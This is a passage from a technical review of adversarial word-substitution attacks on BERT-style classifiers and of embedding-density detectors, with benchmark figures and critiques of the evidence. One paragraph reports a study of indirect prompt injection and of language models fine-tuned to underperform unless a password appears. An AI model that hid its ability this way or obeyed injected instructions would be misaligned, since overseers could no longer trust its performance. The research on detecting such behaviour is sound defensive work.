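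The improvement is large, but it's indirect evidence about where attacked embeddings lie. SAFER, a defence that uses no model of the manifold, came close to Nguyen and Luu's defence in a few settings. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. With BERT on IMDB, it reached 30.7% under BERT-Attack and 41.4% under PWWS. On AG News it did much worse, with 39.3% for BERT under PWWS compared with 70.0% for Nguyen and Luu's defence. Both defences sample randomly, which may disrupt a greedy search that depends on small differences in the classifier's confidence. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the generator with a single connected region used the same sampling and reached only 4.3%.

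Another possible explanation is that assigning each embedding to a separate piece moves it away from the decision boundary. An attacked review that lies just past the boundary may then return to its original side. This would fit the hypothesis if the space between the classes contains no clean reviews, but less well if it also contains clean, lukewarm ones.

BERT-Attack still flipped about 63% of BERT's correct predictions on IMDB, lowering its accuracy from 92.2% to 33.7%. In those cases, BERT mislabeled even the replacement embedding. If the rival view is right, we would expect this for at least some attacks, although a poor replacement could also cause such an error.

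### Missing controls

BERT-Attack differs from random synonym swaps in the source of its words as well as in its use of a search. It takes candidates from a masked language model, and few of its swaps preserve the original meaning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of less suitable words from the effect of the search.

Random swaps and attacks also tend to replace different words. In a film review, a random swap will usually replace a neutral word such as "scene" or "evening", while the attack targets words that express the verdict. Replacing "wonderful" with a vaguer word may make the review ambiguous, whether the change comes from an attack or a random swap.

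The most important difference between the attacks and the random swaps is their effect on the classifier. Successful attacks change the label and usually end close to the decision boundary, while most random swaps keep the label and barely change the classifier's confidence. Low confidence alone could therefore explain the larger distance of the attacked reviews, in which case unattacked reviews with low confidence would show it too.

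Clean reviews that the classifier mislabels or is unsure about would test whether the large distances are specific to attacks. BERT got nearly 8% of the unaltered IMDB test reviews wrong, so such reviews were available, but Nguyen and Luu don't show them as a separate group. If their distances were as large as those of the attacked reviews, the generator would be detecting difficulty, and a detector based on it would flag unaltered reviews with mixed opinions. The case for a specific effect of attacks would be much stronger if the distances were closer to those of other clean reviews.

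Failed attacks, which Yoo and colleagues suggest adding to tests of detectors, would be another useful control, as would attacks that continue past the boundary until the classifier is confident of the wrong label. If an attacked review moved back towards the manifold as the classifier grew more confident, this would suggest that it had been unusual because it was near the boundary. The experiment also used only one attack on one dataset of long reviews.

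### Intrinsic dimension in different layers

Altinisik and colleagues looked at how far attacked inputs move from the manifold in each layer of a network. Their explanation relies on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the data. They estimate it for a whole layer from the ratio μ between each embedding's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to its nearest. If the data have I dimensions, the share of embeddings with a ratio above m is

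P(μ > m) = m^(−I).

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/I), or about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Altinisik and colleagues divide the estimate by the number of coordinates in the layer to compare layers of different widths.

They expect a low intrinsic dimension to produce more off-manifold attacks. If clean embeddings used only 20 of 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction would have on average 2.6% of its squared length within those 20 and the rest off the manifold. If they used 200 dimensions, the share within them would be 26%.

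In BERT and RoBERTa, intrinsic dimension fell with depth on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, and attacked texts moved further from the manifold in later layers. The pattern was broadly reversed in vision models and decoder models (language models that generate text, such as Llama 2), with intrinsic dimension rising with depth and attacked inputs lying furthest from the manifold in the early layers. This suggests that the last layer is the best place to look for attacks on a BERT-style classifier.

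However, the difference in distances between types of model could partly arise because the attacks differed too. Altinisik and colleagues used texts from TextFooler for BERT and RoBERTa, changed image pixels by following gradients for vision models, and added an optimized string of tokens to harmful prompts for decoder models. They described the decoder models' manifold with a separate dataset of ordinary requests, so the attacked prompts also differ from the clean data in subject.

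They also didn't count how many attacked texts were on or off the manifold. Their definition calls a text off-manifold if its PCA reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, but they report average errors for each layer. An average can rise because many texts move a little or a few move a long way.

A simpler explanation for part of the rise in BERT may be that every text starts with the same [CLS] vector, and changes to other words can reach it only through self-attention, layer by layer. An attack must therefore have little effect on [CLS] at first, whatever the shape of the manifold. Altinisik and colleagues use this point to explain why the error in most of the vision and decoder models didn't peak in the first layer, and it applies equally to BERT.

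Altinisik and colleagues also report no control measurements for unaltered or randomly altered test texts. They fitted the manifold to training texts but took the attacked texts from the test set. Fine-tuning makes training and test embeddings less alike, so the error of unaltered test texts might also grow with depth.

Nguyen and Luu's random substitutions raise a further problem for the explanation, because random synonym swaps barely changed the distance to the manifold in the last layer, where intrinsic dimension is low. Word swaps don't behave like shifts in random directions, presumably because the encoder compresses altered texts much as it does clean ones. A low intrinsic dimension makes off-manifold attacks possible, but the attack's search still has to find them.

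A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract links the low intrinsic dimension of later encoder layers to on-manifold examples, the opposite of the 2024 finding. This is probably a mistake, since the same sentence links low intrinsic dimension to off-manifold examples in the other types of model. Altinisik and colleagues' slides for the revised paper also state that a lower intrinsic dimension means more off-manifold examples.

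### Moving the boundary instead of the texts

Altinisik and colleagues used their finding to design SMAAT, a form of adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right label even after a deliberate change to its input. SMAAT makes the changes in the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. In BERT this is the last layer, so SMAAT shifts the [CLS] embedding directly instead of altering the text. It keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the output layer.

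With two classes and w = w₊ − w₋, the worst shift of Euclidean length ε lowers the correct label's lead in the logits by ε‖w‖. In the example with the tilted boundary, the classifier that uses x + 5y has weights of length 5.1, so a shift of 0.5 can remove 2.5 of a typical review's lead of 3. For the classifier that uses only x, a shift of the same length removes at most 0.5. Training against such shifts therefore favours the boundary without the tilt.

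On IMDB, SMAAT raised BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack from 5.4% to 60.8%, well above the 33.7% that Nguyen and Luu reported for their defence. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.2%. The training didn't change the encoder, so each text kept the same embedding and the improvement must come from the output layer. This fits the idea that the original boundary was tilted towards directions that clean texts rarely use. In a separate test on Yelp, adversarial training protected better against TextFooler when it applied its perturbations at later layers.

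These results support the off-manifold explanation for why BERT is easy to attack. They don't show how far real attacked texts lie from the manifold, because the shifts used in training were arbitrary vectors that may not correspond to any text.

### Evidence from larger models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studied six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters using persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points. The method connects all pairs of points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which separate groups of points merge and loops appear and fill in.

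One of their two attacks was indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads. In the other, they fine-tuned two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. For each layer, they compared sets of 4,096 last-token vectors from normal and adversarial inputs. The adversarial sets were generally more spread out, with fewer but larger loops. In the prompt-injection tests, a simple classifier given a summary of these shapes identified every test set correctly in all six models.

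These results don't establish whether attacked texts leave the region of normal embeddings in BERT. An injected instruction adds a new task to the input, while a word substitution attack may change only three words. The models are also decoders, for which Altinisik and colleagues found a different pattern across layers. And a wider spread doesn't show that the vectors have left the manifold, because more varied requests in the inputs could also produce it.

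Telling large sets of texts apart is also far easier than judging one text. Suppose attacked texts scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher on some measure. The AUROC for single texts would be 53%, barely better than chance, but averages over 4,096 texts would differ by 6.4 standard errors and almost never overlap. Fay and colleagues also separated single vectors from one of the models, with accuracies of 87% to 100% depending on the layer and the linear method, but they trained these classifiers on labelled examples of the attack.

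Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argued in *GeoDetect* that attacks on models that combine images and text push embeddings off the manifold. Under their assumptions, an attacked embedding is further on average from a randomly chosen clean one than the original was. This needn't hold for a classifier with well-separated classes. In the previous section's example of two round clouds of reviews, each centred 3 units from the decision boundary, the average squared distance to a random clean review is 20 from the centre of either cloud but only 11 from the point on the boundary midway between them. An attack that moved a text from a centre to that point would bring it closer on average to clean reviews, although few of them would be near it.

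*BERTops* (Chauhan and Kaul, 2022) applied persistent homology to BERT, but only to the [CLS] embeddings of clean training texts. Across ten datasets, attacks succeeded more often where the embeddings of each class were more spread out. A more spread-out class probably has more texts near the decision boundary, and an attacker starting from one of those would need to move its embedding only a short distance, perhaps without leaving the region of normal embeddings.

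## How well density-based detectors perform

A detector has to identify individual attacked texts, which can be hard even when attacked texts differ from clean ones on average. Yoo and colleagues measured how well several detectors do this, and published a benchmark of attacked texts and a new density-based detector, robust density estimation (RDE).

### The benchmark

To build the benchmark, Yoo and colleagues used TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted to attack BERT, RoBERTa and two older types of neural network on test texts from IMDB, AG News, SST-2 and Yelp. Publishing the attacked texts saves other researchers computing time, since TF-adjusted can take 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDB reviews.

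A detection test also needs clean texts, and the benchmark supports two ways of choosing them:

- In Scenario 1, the researcher draws two separate samples from the test set, attacks the texts in one and uses the other as the clean texts.
- In Scenario 2, a single sample serves both purposes, so every adversarial example has its own original among the clean texts.

Both scenarios keep only successful attacks on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The clean group also includes texts that the classifier mislabels without any attack.

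In Scenario 1, the researcher can choose the ratio of attacked to clean texts, and the main experiments use roughly equal numbers of each. In Scenario 2, the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 99% of reviews, PWWS on 97%, BAE on 64% and TF-adjusted on 11%. On AG News, BAE succeeded on 14% of texts and TF-adjusted on 5%.

### RDE and its results

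RDE needs access to the classifier's embeddings and training texts, but no examples of attacks. It uses kernel PCA and the minimum covariance determinant estimator to fit a Gaussian to each class, which takes about 25 seconds. It then flags texts that have a low density under the Gaussian for their predicted class.

The table shows the results for BERT in Scenario 1. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of attacks that RDE caught at a 10% false positive rate.

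| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97.7% / 96.6% | 95.2% / 87.8% | 96.9% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 98.8% |
| AG News | 96.9% / 95.8% | 95.4% / 88.7% | 96.9% / 96.6% | 97.5% / 98.2% |
| Yelp | 96.4% / 97.9% | 94.9% / 92.7% | 96.2% / 97.1% | 96.4% / 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 87.7% / 66.1% | 86.6% / 54.3% | 81.0% / 48.0% | not tested |

The paper defines the true positive rate as the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, which is precision. But the figures can't be precision, because many of them exceed 91%, the highest precision possible with equal numbers of attacked and clean texts and a 10% false positive rate.

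Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with three other detectors that need no training on attacks. One fits a plain Gaussian to the full embeddings. Another uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. The third, FGWS, looks for rare words, although its frequency threshold was set using examples of each attack. RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier (BERT or RoBERTa).

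The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 86.7% and RDE 86.6%. That difference is within sampling error, but at a 10% false positive rate, FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacks and RDE caught 54.3%. FGWS also caught more attacks than RDE in four other combinations, all with PWWS.

RDE does much worse on SST-2 than on the other datasets, with both BERT and RoBERTa. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the texts are short. Some of the BAE texts that RDE misses may also not be real attacks, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers agreed with the original label for only 55.4% of BAE's texts. If the other 44.6% had changed sentiment and their embeddings looked normal for the new class, a perfect detector with a 10% false positive rate would flag only about 60% of BAE's texts. Part of the reason for RDE's low detection rate of 48% on SST-2 may therefore be the benchmark.

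RDE also detects misspellings to some extent. On 3,000 texts with typos, its AUROC was between 91% and 93% for BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB and AG News.

### What the two corrections add

Kernel PCA accounts for most of RDE's advantage over a plain Gaussian, and the minimum covariance determinant estimator matters mainly on SST-2. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate.

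| Test | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | With both (RDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler, BERT | 86.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| AG News, TextFooler, BERT | 77.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler, BERT | 33.3% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| SST-2, PWWS, RoBERTa | 33.1% | 53.1% | 67.7% |

Ordinary PCA helps less than kernel PCA. On IMDB with TextFooler, replacing kernel PCA with ordinary PCA lowered the share of attacks caught from 96.3% to 89.5% for BERT and from 98.5% to 94.7% for RoBERTa. The nonlinear transformation therefore adds to the benefit of removing low-variance directions.

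The plain Gaussian can also perform poorly. On Yelp with TextFooler, its AUROC was 96.3% for RoBERTa but only 66.5% for BERT, while RDE reached 96.4% for BERT. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran both detectors for comparison with their own, which looks for words that don't fit their context. They found a similar gap, with 65.1% for the plain Gaussian and 96.3% for RDE.

Neither paper explains why BERT's embeddings on Yelp cause this failure, but the tiny eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are a likely reason. If so, a defender could notice the problem without any attacked texts by checking whether new clean reviews get far larger distances than the training reviews did.

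The rerun covered BERT on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, and RDE's AUROC stayed within about two points of the original results. The share of attacks caught was less stable, falling from 92.7% to 83.8% for PWWS on Yelp. Zhu and colleagues also timed the detectors on 2,444 AG News texts. RDE took 63.9 seconds, compared with 40.6 for the plain Gaussian and 8.9 for running the classifier alone.

### Why the strictest attack is easy to detect

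RDE detected a larger share of adversarial texts from TF-adjusted than from TextFooler on all three datasets where both attacks were tested on BERT, even though TF-adjusted makes smaller changes and people find its texts harder to spot.

One possible reason is a selection effect. TF-adjusted succeeds on only 11% of IMDB reviews, presumably those already close to the decision boundary, such as reviews with mixed opinions. Their embeddings may have been unusual even before the attack changed any words. RDE would then be detecting reviews that are easy to attack rather than the effects of the attack.

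This can be checked in Scenario 2 because the clean group contains the original of every attacked review. For TF-adjusted on IMDB, there are about nine clean reviews for each attacked review, so the originals make up about a ninth of the clean group. RDE's AUROC was 98.6%, so a clean review looked more suspicious than an attacked one in only 1.4% of comparisons. Even if all of those comparisons involved an original, the attacked reviews would still look more suspicious than the originals about 87% of the time.

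The word changes themselves therefore make a large difference to the score. Part of that difference may come from the new label, because RDE compares the original text with one class and the attacked text with the other.

In another test, Yoo and colleagues counted failed attacks as adversarial. RDE's AUROC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, which fail often, and changed little for TextFooler and PWWS. RDE evidently scores failed attacks as less anomalous than successful ones. This suggests that it detects more than odd wording, but the evidence is weak because some failed attacks barely change the text. A better comparison would match failed and successful attacks by the number of words changed.

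### Nine attacks and halfspace-mass depth

STAKEOUT, a benchmark by Colombo and colleagues, covers BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, AG News and SST-2. It tests detectors against the four attacks in the earlier benchmark and five more. Of the added attacks, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and one by Pruthi and colleagues misspell words, while IGA (a genetic algorithm) and one by Kuleshov and colleagues replace them. The clean and attacked texts come from separate samples, as in Scenario 1, and each test is repeated with ten different draws.

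Their detector, LAROUSSE, scores an embedding by its halfspace-mass depth in the predicted class. Like RDE, it needs no examples of attacks. For BERT, its mean AUROC over all attacks and datasets was 92.0%, compared with 88.8% for Mahalanobis distance. The difference in false alarms was much larger. At a threshold that catches 90% of attacks, LAROUSSE wrongly flagged 32.1% of clean texts and Mahalanobis distance 49.7%. For RoBERTa, the false-alarm rates were 29.0% and 44.1%.

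Even with the best possible threshold, LAROUSSE misclassified 19.5% of texts for BERT and 17.9% for RoBERTa. By comparison, the classifiers mislabel fewer than 10% of clean texts.

These results don't show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE. Colombo and colleagues say their Mahalanobis baseline follows RDE, but their formula omits RDE's kernel PCA and minimum covariance determinant estimator. The baseline's performance also depends on where in the network it is applied. When applied to the logits, it wrongly flagged 32.3% of clean texts, almost the same share as LAROUSSE.

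STAKEOUT can be roughly compared with RDE because both studies appear to use the same BERT classifiers, with matching accuracies on IMDB, AG News and SST-2. The table gives the AUROC for BERT, averaged over the three datasets. The left two columns come from RDE's benchmark and the right two from STAKEOUT.

| Attack | Plain Gaussian | RDE | Mahalanobis distance | LAROUSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 89.3% | 94.1% | 89.8% | 93.3% |
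| PWWS | 87.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| BAE | 87.8% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 91.3% |

The plain Gaussian and the Mahalanobis baseline differ by at most half a point, which suggests that they are nearly the same detector and that the two benchmarks are about equally hard. RDE beats LAROUSSE by 0.3 to 1.1 points on all three attacks. LAROUSSE's halfspace-mass depth therefore seems to be a simpler way to get most of RDE's improvement.

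### Variation between attacks, datasets and samples

LAROUSSE's false positive rate varies widely around its mean, depending on the attack. The following results are for BERT, averaged over the datasets, with the threshold again set to catch 90% of attacks.

| Attack | Type of change | LAROUSSE AUROC | Clean texts flagged by LAROUSSE | Clean texts flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
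| TF-adjusted | words | 96.9% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| TextFooler | words | 93.3% | 18.3% | 34.9% |
| BAE | words | 91.3% | 22.9% | 39.3% |
| PWWS | words | 91.3% | 28.6% | 44.3% |
| TextBugger | mainly characters | 94.6% | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Kuleshov | words | 91.9% | 47.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 91.6% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| IGA | words | 90.1% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| Pruthi | characters | 85.8% | 68.9% | 67.0% |

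The nine rates for LAROUSSE average about 37%, above the overall mean of 32.1%, so the two averages probably weight the runs differently.

LAROUSSE has the fewest false alarms on exactly the four attacks that the earlier benchmark included. Results on those attacks may therefore overstate how well a detector handles others. For example, LAROUSSE's AUROC is slightly higher on Kuleshov's attack than on BAE and PWWS, but catching 90% of the texts from Kuleshov's attack produces far more false alarms. This can happen when most attacked texts are easy to detect but a minority look like clean ones.

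In Colombo and colleagues' tests on BERT, LAROUSSE wrongly flagged an average of 31% of clean texts for the six word-level attacks and 50% for the three that mainly change characters. These figures suggest that character-level attacks are harder to detect on BERT, although the paper concludes that word-level attacks are harder.

The dataset affects detection as much as the attack does. Averaged over both classifiers, LAROUSSE wrongly flagged 14.5% of clean texts on IMDB, 39.8% on AG News and 42.8% on SST-2, while Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 30.5%, 37.2% and 71.3%. LAROUSSE therefore did better on the two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, but had slightly more false alarms than the simpler Mahalanobis score on AG News.

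Results also depend on which clean texts are in the test. For the Kuleshov and Pruthi attacks on IMDB, the false positive rate varied by more than 30 percentage points between random draws. AUROC was more stable because it averages over all thresholds. A defender who sets a threshold from one small clean sample could get far more false alarms than expected.

### Distances in several layers or models

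*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) presents two detectors that measure a text's distances to other texts. Both detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, unlike RDE and LAROUSSE.

One detector adapts local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from images. It estimates the LID of the [CLS] vector in each of BERT's 12 layers, and a logistic regression uses the 12 estimates to classify the text as clean or attacked. Using several layers is reasonable, since attacks may leave traces outside the last one. When Colombo and colleagues measured the distance between the sets of clean and attacked embeddings at each layer, the last few layers separated them best, but the best layer depended on the dataset.

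The other detector, MDRE, uses four models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. In each model, it measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. A logistic regression then combines the four distances. Combining models is meant to make up for the weaknesses of any one set of embeddings.

Liu and colleagues tested both on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The word-level attack used a genetic algorithm, and the phrase-level attack translated a text into another language and back. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

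| Dataset | Attack | LID accuracy | MDRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | characters | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| IMDB | words | 84.1% | 75.6% |
| IMDB | phrases | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| MultiNLI | characters | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| MultiNLI | words | 58.5% | 63.2% |
| MultiNLI | phrases | 61.5% | 68.1% |

LID averages about 77%, compared with around 90% or more in most earlier tests on images. Word substitution is the hardest attack to detect on both datasets, and on MultiNLI the detectors are not much better than guessing. This is a poor result for methods trained on examples of the same attack they are tested on. RDE doesn't use such examples, and its results for TextFooler on IMDB work out to 93.3% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial texts, although the attacks differ.

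Combining four models barely improved the detection of word substitution on IMDB, where BERT's distances alone gave an accuracy of 75.4%. The low accuracy on MultiNLI may be partly because the clean texts came from different sources than the training data. Liu and colleagues note that both detectors are sensitive to such differences.

*Text-Defend*, by Omar and Sukthankar, proposes using the local outlier factor to filter attacked texts out of training data. The method applies kernel PCA, then computes the factor from each text's 20 nearest neighbours. The paper reports better results than two other detectors in most tests, but its figures aren't reliable evidence. Of the 27 figures for BERT on AG News, 24 are identical to those that Yoo and colleagues had published for BERT on IMDB under different attacks, which is too many matches to be plausibly due to chance. Eight of the nine figures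 for the local outlier factor match Yoo and colleagues' figures for the plain Gaussian.

The reported threshold is also puzzling. The method flags texts with a local outlier factor above 0.5, but normal texts have a factor near 1, so it would flag almost everything.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Testing on equal numbers of attacked and clean texts makes a detector look more useful than it would be in most real settings. For TF-adjusted on AG News with BERT, RDE's AUROC fell only slightly, from 97.5% in Scenario 1 to 96.6% in Scenario 2. But its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, fell from 95.4% to 47.4% because clean texts far outnumbered attacks in Scenario 2. The lower score implies that only about 31% of the texts RDE flagged were attacks.

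If a share π of all texts are attacks, the precision is

π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that 1% of texts are attacks. Among 10,000 texts there are then 100 attacks and 9,900 clean texts. LAROUSSE's average rates for BERT give 90 correct alarms and about 3,178 false ones, so it is right in under 3% of its alarms. RDE does better at its rates for TextFooler on IMDB, but it is still right only about 9% of the time.

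| Detector and test (BERT) | TPR | FPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, STAKEOUT average | 90% | 49.7% | 90 | 4,920 | 1.8% |
| LAROUSSE, STAKEOUT average | 90% | 32.1% | 90 | 3,178 | 2.8% |
| RDE, BAE on SST-2 | 48.0% | 10% | 48 | 990 | 4.6% |
| RDE, TextFooler on IMDB | 96.6% | 10% | 97 | 990 | 8.9% |
| LAROUSSE, TF-adjusted average | 90% | 7.9% | 90 | 782 | 10.3% |

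A detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be right. Neither benchmark reports how many attacks the detectors catch at such a low false positive rate, but one of RDE's results sets an upper limit on that number.

Against TF-adjusted on Yelp with BERT, RDE had an AUROC of 96.4% and caught 99.8% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate. AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates, so those above 10% contribute at least 89.8 of the 96.4 points, and those below 10% contribute at most 6.6 of a possible 10. Because the true positive rate can't fall as the false positive rate rises, RDE can have caught at most about three-quarters of these attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If 1% of texts were attacks, only about 43% of its alarms would be right even at that maximum.

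A detector with a precision of 9% can still help select texts for a closer check, because a flagged text is nine times as likely to be an attack as a random one. It is less suited to discarding every flagged review, the use that Yoo and colleagues propose. At a 10% false positive rate, a company studying its customers' opinions would lose a tenth of its genuine reviews. If the detector mostly flags reviews with mixed opinions or unusual wording, the remaining reviews would also be a biased sample.

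## Telling attacks from other unusual texts

The detection benchmarks contain attacked texts and clean ones from the same dataset. A deployed film-review classifier will also receive other kinds of text that can get a high suspicion score. The table gives an example of each kind, with illustrative probabilities.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct label | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | "the cast is wondrous and the quiet storyline never lags" | positive | negative, 0.53 |
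| Out-of-distribution | "The car park was full and nobody answered the phone" | none | negative, 0.97 |
| Clean but misclassified | "Two hours I will treasure, mostly for the nap" | negative | positive, 0.96 |
| Correct but low-confidence | "Slow to start, but the ending just about saves it" | positive | positive, 0.56 |

A defender would want to handle each of these kinds of text differently. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, suggest trying to undo the changes in an attacked text before classifying it, and giving an out-of-distribution text no label. The sarcastic review needs a human reader, while the lukewarm one needs no special handling.

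Some definitions of "unusual" deliberately group attacks with other unusual inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts adversarial changes as a covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct way to label them doesn't. A change of background in a photograph belongs to the same category. A detector of covariate shift should therefore flag both, and its score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

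### Which out-of-distribution texts stand out

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize what a user wants from a dialogue system. They tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out requests that the system doesn't support. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 kinds of supported request, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for confidence, the probability of the predicted label. With thresholds that caught 95% of unsupported requests, distance wrongly flagged 6.8% of supported ones and confidence wrongly flagged 11.6%. Distance also did better on the other two datasets, by 0.5 and 2.3 points of AUROC.

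The fine-tuned embeddings help explain this result. The class averages were almost at right angles to one another and had nearly the same length, and supported requests lay close to them. Supported requests therefore varied mostly along about as many directions as there were classes. Unsupported requests stood out in the remaining directions, where supported ones hardly varied. RDE's kernel PCA discards low-variance components, so RDE may be less sensitive to out-of-distribution text than plain Mahalanobis distance. Podolskiy and colleagues' study predates RDE, so it could not test this.

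Mahalanobis distance often failed to flag unsupported requests that were close in meaning to supported ones. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a text message aloud, although the system supported only sending one.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways new text can differ from the training data. A background shift changes features unrelated to the label, as when a classifier for film reviews receives book reviews, while a semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when a news classifier receives articles on a new topic.

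Confidence should be a poor guide to background shifts. Suppose that a text has semantic features s and background features b, which are independent of each other, and that b is also unrelated to the label y. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | s, b) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)] = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s).

The background features cancel, so a perfect classifier would be equally confident whatever they were.

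Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with perplexity under a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on the same texts. Perplexity estimates the density of the words and doesn't use the classifier's embeddings, so these results are stronger evidence about confidence than about embedding distance.

| Training texts | New texts | Type of shift | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
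|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 82.6% | 96.9% |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| IMDB | IMDB reviews edited to reverse the verdict | semantic | 63.7% | 53.5% |

The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on SST-2. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would correctly identify them as coming from another source, but it would discard labels that were nearly all correct.

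The edited IMDB reviews resemble attacks in that people changed as few words as they could. Neither score detected them well, and even a simple classifier trained on examples of them reached only 77.5%. Small edits alone evidently aren't enough to make a text stand out on these scores. Attacked texts may stand out more because their replacement words are odder, or because the texts end up near the decision boundary.

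### What fine-tuning does to embedding distance

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) applied Mahalanobis distance to RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns below show the share of out-of-distribution texts that the detector missed when its threshold flagged 5% of normal texts.

| Normal texts | Out-of-distribution texts | AUROC, not fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned | Missed, not fine-tuned | Missed, fine-tuned |
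|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB reviews | 99.0% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | 99.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News, some topics | News, other topics | 55.0% | 87.7% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's embeddings form a separate cluster for each source of text. This makes texts from another source easy to detect, but new topics from the same source fall inside the existing cluster. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class, and unfamiliar texts then tend to land near or between the classes they most resemble. Longer training can make these texts harder to detect. With one version of fine-tuning, the AUROC for distinguishing newsgroup posts from a set of sentence pairs fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten.

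Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently helped. This seems to contradict the first two rows, but many of their out-of-distribution texts were new kinds of request to the same sort of system, so their tests are closer to the third row.

In fine-tuned models, embedding distance detects many changes of source or subject, but it is less reliable when the new texts express familiar labels in another style. It also misses new classes that are close in meaning to old ones. Uppaal and colleagues found that distance consistently beat scores based on the classifier's output, so on this kind of text it measures something beyond the classifier's confidence.

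More recent work has identified limits that a better distance measure can't remove. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training pushes a classifier to learn only features that help separate its own classes. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, because the dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'.

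Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on both normal and out-of-distribution embeddings. On difficult image datasets, even these classifiers couldn't separate the two groups completely. When the embeddings do contain the information needed to separate them, the defender still has to know which directions to use. Choosing the best principal components for each out-of-distribution dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best components for one dataset could make detection worse on another.

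In their language test, Li and colleagues used BART, another transformer, fine-tuned on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty, set to accept 95% of normal texts, also accepted more than 92% of the texts from two other datasets.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that robust covariance estimates consistently beat the standard estimate when each class has only a few training examples. RDE makes the same kind of correction with the minimum covariance determinant. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out a weakness of detectors that average a text's token vectors before measuring the distance. Two tokens at −3 and 3 have the same average as two at −1 and 1, so the unusual pair looks normal. This weakness doesn't directly affect detectors that use [CLS].

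### Attacked texts look normal until the last layers

Chiang and Lee compared attacked and out-of-distribution texts within the same classifiers. They used BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB, SST-2 or AG News, and took the attacked texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. For out-of-distribution texts, they used the other datasets and Yelp. In most comparisons, they sampled 500 texts of each kind. They fitted a Gaussian model with a shared covariance matrix to the training embeddings in each of the 12 layers.

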